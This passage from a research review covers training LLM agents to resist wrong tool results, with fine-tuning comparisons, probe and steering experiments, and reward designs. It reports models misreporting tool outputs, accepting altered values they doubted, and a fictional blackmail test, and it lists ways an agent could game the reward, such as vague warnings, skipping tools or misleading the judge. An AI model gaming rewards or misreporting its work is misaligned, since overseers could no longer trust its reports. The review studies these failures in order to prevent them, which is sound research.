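| Mistral 7B | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 | No |

Gemma with SFT did best because it improved on both measures, and so became better at telling right tool results from wrong ones. It was the only combination that passed under each of the three prompt wordings separately, but it still kept only 26.9% of its correct answers.

Mistral with SFT mostly learned to distrust the tool. It had by far the largest gain in retention, so a tester who measured only retention would have chosen it. By the break-even calculation used for the prompts, this training would help a model that knows a quarter of the answers only if the tool were wrong more than about two thirds of the time.

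Mistral also became 57.7 percentage points less likely to decline to answer after a tool error. Seven of the eight trained versions declined less often, as did all 12 combinations of a model with one of the prompts that Varlamov and colleagues tested, for a total of 19 out of 20.

The training examples may explain the loss, though the researchers did not test this. Every example ended in a definite answer, and none contained a tool error. The examples also used the verified answer whether or not the model knew it. Llama 8B knew about 30% of the answers, so in roughly 70% of the examples with a wrong tool result, training pushed it to guess a name it could not recall. Adding examples in which the agent declines to answer or asks for another check might prevent the loss.

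### Fine-tuning search agents

Yang and colleagues trained three larger models on search tasks and tested them on the search questions from their main study. They compared four kinds of training:

- SFT on 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- SFT on the same runs plus 64 in which the agent resisted a wrong result.
- DPO on 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong result, preferring the one that resisted it.
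- GRPO on 452 questions, each with a correct and an altered search result, with a reward for a correct final answer.

The table gives the changes in percentage points. "Accuracy" is how often the agent answers correctly when given correct results (higher is better), and "adoption" is how often it accepts wrong results (lower is better).

| Training | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B adoption | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B adoption | Gemma-4-31B accuracy | Gemma-4-31B adoption |
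|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| SFT with resistance | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that made all three models adopt fewer wrong results, but for GPT-OSS and Gemma the change could be due to chance. Qwen still adopted 78.4% of the wrong results after its 4.8-point improvement.

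SFT may have reduced accuracy so much partly because GPT-OSS and Gemma had to imitate another model's way of working, which is the weakness that *SENTINEL* describes. Qwen produced all the SFT examples and lost the least accuracy. In GRPO, each model learned from its own attempts, and accuracy barely changed.

GRPO may have had too little to learn from, because it used only four attempts per prompt. Before training, Qwen adopted a wrong result 83% of the time. At that rate, four independent attempts would all adopt it 47% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from that group. The actual share could be higher, because attempts by one model tend to agree, or lower, because some of the training results were easier to reject than those in the test. The reward also gave no credit for expressing doubt, so an agent that couldn't recall the answer had nothing to gain from admitting it.

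A fifth method, distillation, did the most damage. A smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities a teacher model gave to the same words. Yang and colleagues trained three versions, with wrong results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the examples. Accuracy when the results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

The trained models also received the planted answer much less often. The version trained on 80% wrong results received it in 91 runs, compared with 359 for the original. This trained version had probably stopped searching in about three quarters of its runs. Gemma-4-12B gets 45.5% of these questions right without a tool, so searching in only a quarter of runs would give an accuracy of about 57%, close to the 58.6% the trained version scored.

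### A signal that doesn't govern the answer

Training might fail because the model has no sign that a result is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested for such a sign with probes, simple classifiers that here used the model's internal activity to distinguish correct numbers from altered ones. They recorded this activity just after the code executor returned its first number, and used only runs in which the agent went on to accept that number.

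It did so almost perfectly. A standard score for such a classifier is the chance that it ranks a random altered case above a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. On problems they had not seen in training, the probes scored 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

The researchers then tried activation steering. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between correct and altered results, and added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it wrote its answer. Each row below covers 100 problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

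| Model | Steering strength | Adopted the altered number | Right despite altered results | Right with correct results | No usable answer with altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% | 27% |
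| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 10% |

A light push helped Qwen somewhat, while a strong push nearly stopped it from adopting altered numbers but also left it unable to do arithmetic with a working tool. Gemma's accuracy with altered results rose most, to 36%, when the researchers pushed in the opposite direction at a strength of −0.5, so the direction they found does not simply control how much a model relies on its tools.

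A model may carry such a clear signal and still give the wrong answer because the probe is detecting something less useful than "this result is wrong". The altered numbers differed from the correct ones in visible ways, such as a reversed sign, and a probe can pick up on any consistent difference. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to produce its answer.

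Another possibility is that the signal contains doubt but no alternative answer. Varlamov and colleagues found evidence for this when they steered two models on an earlier version of *MemToC*. Pushing Gemma towards the tool made it follow the tool 25 points more often. Pushing either model towards its own memory just before it answered brought back the remembered answer in at most 5% of cases. When pushed harder, the models dropped the tool's answer but didn't give the remembered one either. Many of the internal features associated with a model keeping its own answer related to contrast, error and evidence, and hardly any related to the fact in question.

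Steering the part of Gemma that represented the tool's output at high strength sometimes made the model give its own answer but attribute it to the tool. For example, it wrote that the output named Grace Kelly when the output named someone else. Claude Opus 4.6's false report of 491 was similar, and a user would have no way to detect either error.

Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation for why models defer to a faulty tool. In Yang's arithmetic runs, the Qwen reasoning models often doubted the tool's altered value and wrote the correct one in their reasoning, but still gave the altered value as their answer. Rewarding agents for using reliable tools could teach them to defer in this way, but neither study tested this.

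### Rewarding the decision after the first search

A reward for the final answer comes long after the moment at which an agent should have changed course. Zhang and colleagues placed the reward at that moment when they trained NIS-8B, a small model based on Qwen3-8B. They began with SFT, using examples in which a stronger model had chosen the next step after seeing the search results as outside material. They then used GRPO on 9,964 prompts. Each prompt stopped just after the agent's first search, and the agent made 32 attempts at a single decision: search again, open a page or finish. The reward was

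R = 0.1 × R_format + 0.9 × R_action

R_format is 1 if the agent wrote a valid tool call or answer. R_action is 1 for a good choice, 0.7 for the right kind of action done badly, and 0 for the wrong kind. An agent that opened a page when it should have searched again scored 0.1, and one that searched again with a better query scored 1. To keep costs down, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a marking guide for each prompt in advance, and a cheaper model used it to score every attempt.

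On IBIS, NIS-8B rejected 66.9% of useless results from its own search and 68.6% of those from outside. Its gap was 1.6 points, compared with 14 to 39 points for the other models. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the training, because Zhang and colleagues report no IBIS figures for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The training prompts were also built the same way as the test.

A small gap between how well a model rejects useless results from its own search and from outside doesn't show that it has good judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected useless results from its own search about as often as NIS-8B did, but its gap was much larger because it was far better at rejecting those from outside. In the full research system, NIS-8B answered 63.6% of GAIA questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o's 61.8%, which is a strong result for a model of its size.

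The marking guide has a weakness. An agent that should search again but only repeats its old query still scores 0.73 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), even though the repeated query will probably return the same useless results.

### Rewarding the handling of sources

Zhao and colleagues built a reward for how an answer uses its sources. It takes the question, all the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, and applies six checks in order:

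1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Those documents have independent origins.
4. If the sources conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If the sources agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they support. If they conflict, it states which source gives which version.
6. If the answer settles a conflict, it weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency.

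The label is the number of the first check the answer fails, or 7 if it passes all that apply. The researchers trained small models to assign these labels, using 17,477 examples from constructed search runs. On a test of 1,160 runs, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave the right label 38.3% of the time. SFT raised this to 54.7%, GRPO alone to 73.5%, and SFT followed by GRPO to 83.9%. The best much larger model they tested scored 86.6% but wrote over six times as much text per label, which matters when a developer has to score every attempt during training.

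They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results, using only the 4B model's labels as the reward. A label of y gave a reward of (y − 1)/6. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the answers to 512 questions before and after training. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Most of this improvement is in citations. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Before training, 161 answers reached the conflict check, and 63 of them (39%) missed a conflict. After training, 316 reached it, and 110 (35%) missed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it provides little evidence that the agent got better at acknowledging conflicts.

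The order of the checks may be one reason. An answer that ignores a conflict earns 0.5 if its citations are good, while an answer that openly relies on a single source earns 0.17. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a developer would need to add a check for that.

### A proposed recipe

The proposed recipe below combines parts of these studies, and the combination is untested. Its central part is the mirrored pair, two training cases with the same evidence but opposite earlier conclusions. The right answer and the right report are the same in both cases, so an agent can't do well by sticking to its earlier conclusion.

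Mirrored pairs alone would teach an agent to distrust its notes, so the training set also needs matched cases in which it should keep its conclusion or has no conflict to report. Sun and colleagues did something similar for testing, with a control set of tasks on which the model was already right or had no strong belief. For the slow website, the cases might be:

| Earlier conclusion | What the tools then return | Right conclusion | What the user should read |
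|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Strong evidence for the page code, and some database timeouts | Page code | The page code is the likely cause, but the timeouts don't fit |
| Page code | The same results | Page code | The same report |
| Database | More evidence for the database | Database | No mention of a conflict |
| Database, with strong evidence | A weak result against it | Database | The weak result, if it could affect what the user does |
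| Database, with little evidence | An error message | Undecided | What the agent could not check |

Developers would have to construct most of these cases, because ordinary runs contain too few. In one set of natural runs, Zhao and colleagues found 72 examples for the check on attributing a conflict to its sources, compared with about 976 per check in their constructed set. Training on the constructed set made the 4B judge 12.6 points more accurate and the 8B judge 20.2 points more accurate than training on the same amount of natural data.

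SFT or DPO should come before GRPO, so that the agent already revises wrong conclusions in some attempts, which GRPO can then compare with the others. The SFT examples should come from the agent's own successful attempts where possible, given what happened to GPT-OSS and Gemma.

The reward should give separate credit for the answer and the report, for example

R = R_answer + 0.5 × R_report

where each part lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer with a proper report earns 1.5, a correct answer without one earns 1, a wrong answer that reports the conflict earns 0.5, and a wrong answer that hides it earns nothing. Where the right outcome is "undecided", R_answer should reward declining. A small charge for each extra check, like the one Zhang and Shou place on long reflections, would discourage an agent from checking everything.

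In cases without a conflict, R_report is 1 if the agent doesn't claim one. If a share c of the cases contains a conflict, an agent that always flags one gets an average R_report of c, and an agent that never does gets 1 − c. At c = 5%, an agent that never flags a conflict would average 0.95, so training on a realistic mix would teach the agent to say nothing. At 50%, neither habit has an advantage. But an agent trained on that mix may expect too many conflicts in real use, so the developer should measure its false alarms on ordinary traffic.

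### How an agent could game the reward

Training finds whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour that nobody wanted.

| Shortcut | A way to block it |
|---|---|
| Flag a conflict in every answer | Give no report credit for a flag in a matched case without a conflict |
| Write a vague warning, such as "some data was inconclusive" | Require the report to name both sources and what each returned, and compare it with the tool results |
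| Report a trivial difference and leave out the important one | Give credit only for the conflict that affects the answer |
| Drop every earlier conclusion | Include cases in which strong earlier evidence should win |
| Call fewer tools, so that no conflict appears | Count tool calls, and include questions that the agent can't answer without them |
| Recognise planted evidence by its style | Match the planted text to real results, and vary its position |
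| Write in a way that misleads the judge | Use programs for checks that don't need a model, and have people review a sample |

Several of these have already happened in some form. Yang's distilled models probably searched less, and Mistral came to rely less on its tool in general. To hide which documents they had planted, Zhao and colleagues matched them to the style of the real ones, inserted them at random positions and planted the same number in every type of case.

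They also describe a useful test for inflated scores. If all the supporting documents come from one source, no honest answer can get past the third check. A higher score means the judge made an error or the agent has learned to present copies as independent confirmation.

### Whether narrow training carries over

An agent could learn to handle planted conflicts in search results and still dismiss a surprising test result. The closest evidence on whether such training transfers comes from *MemToC*, in which Varlamov and colleagues tested some of their trained models on multiple-choice science questions from another source. Gemma, trained with DPO, kept 78.1% of its correct answers when the wrong answer came as a bare value, up from 66.9%. When the wrong answer came inside a passage, the share rose only from 31.4% to 36.1%. The training's harm also carried over, as Gemma declined to answer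 20.6% of unanswerable questions, down from 28.2%.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for ethical behaviour in older Claude models. One test gave a model the chance to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Training on examples of good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the reasoning behind those responses lowered it to 3%. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training on text in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test as training on about 28 times as much text modelled on the test.

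These results may not apply here, because weighing evidence is a different skill from refusing to blackmail someone. Still, they suggest including reasons in the SFT examples, such as why an hourly average can't rule out a two-minute spike and which figures could. They also suggest that cases resembling the training examples are a poor test of whether the training worked.

A developer should therefore keep some tools out of training. For example, the developer could train an agent on conflicts in search results and database records, then test it on conflicts involving a code executor and a second agent's summaries. Before and after training, the developer should measure the index D, accuracy, needless reversals, false alarms and abstention after tool errors, separately for familiar and unfamiliar tools. If D falls only for the familiar tools, the agent has learned to handle those tools but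 may still protect its earlier conclusions when using others.
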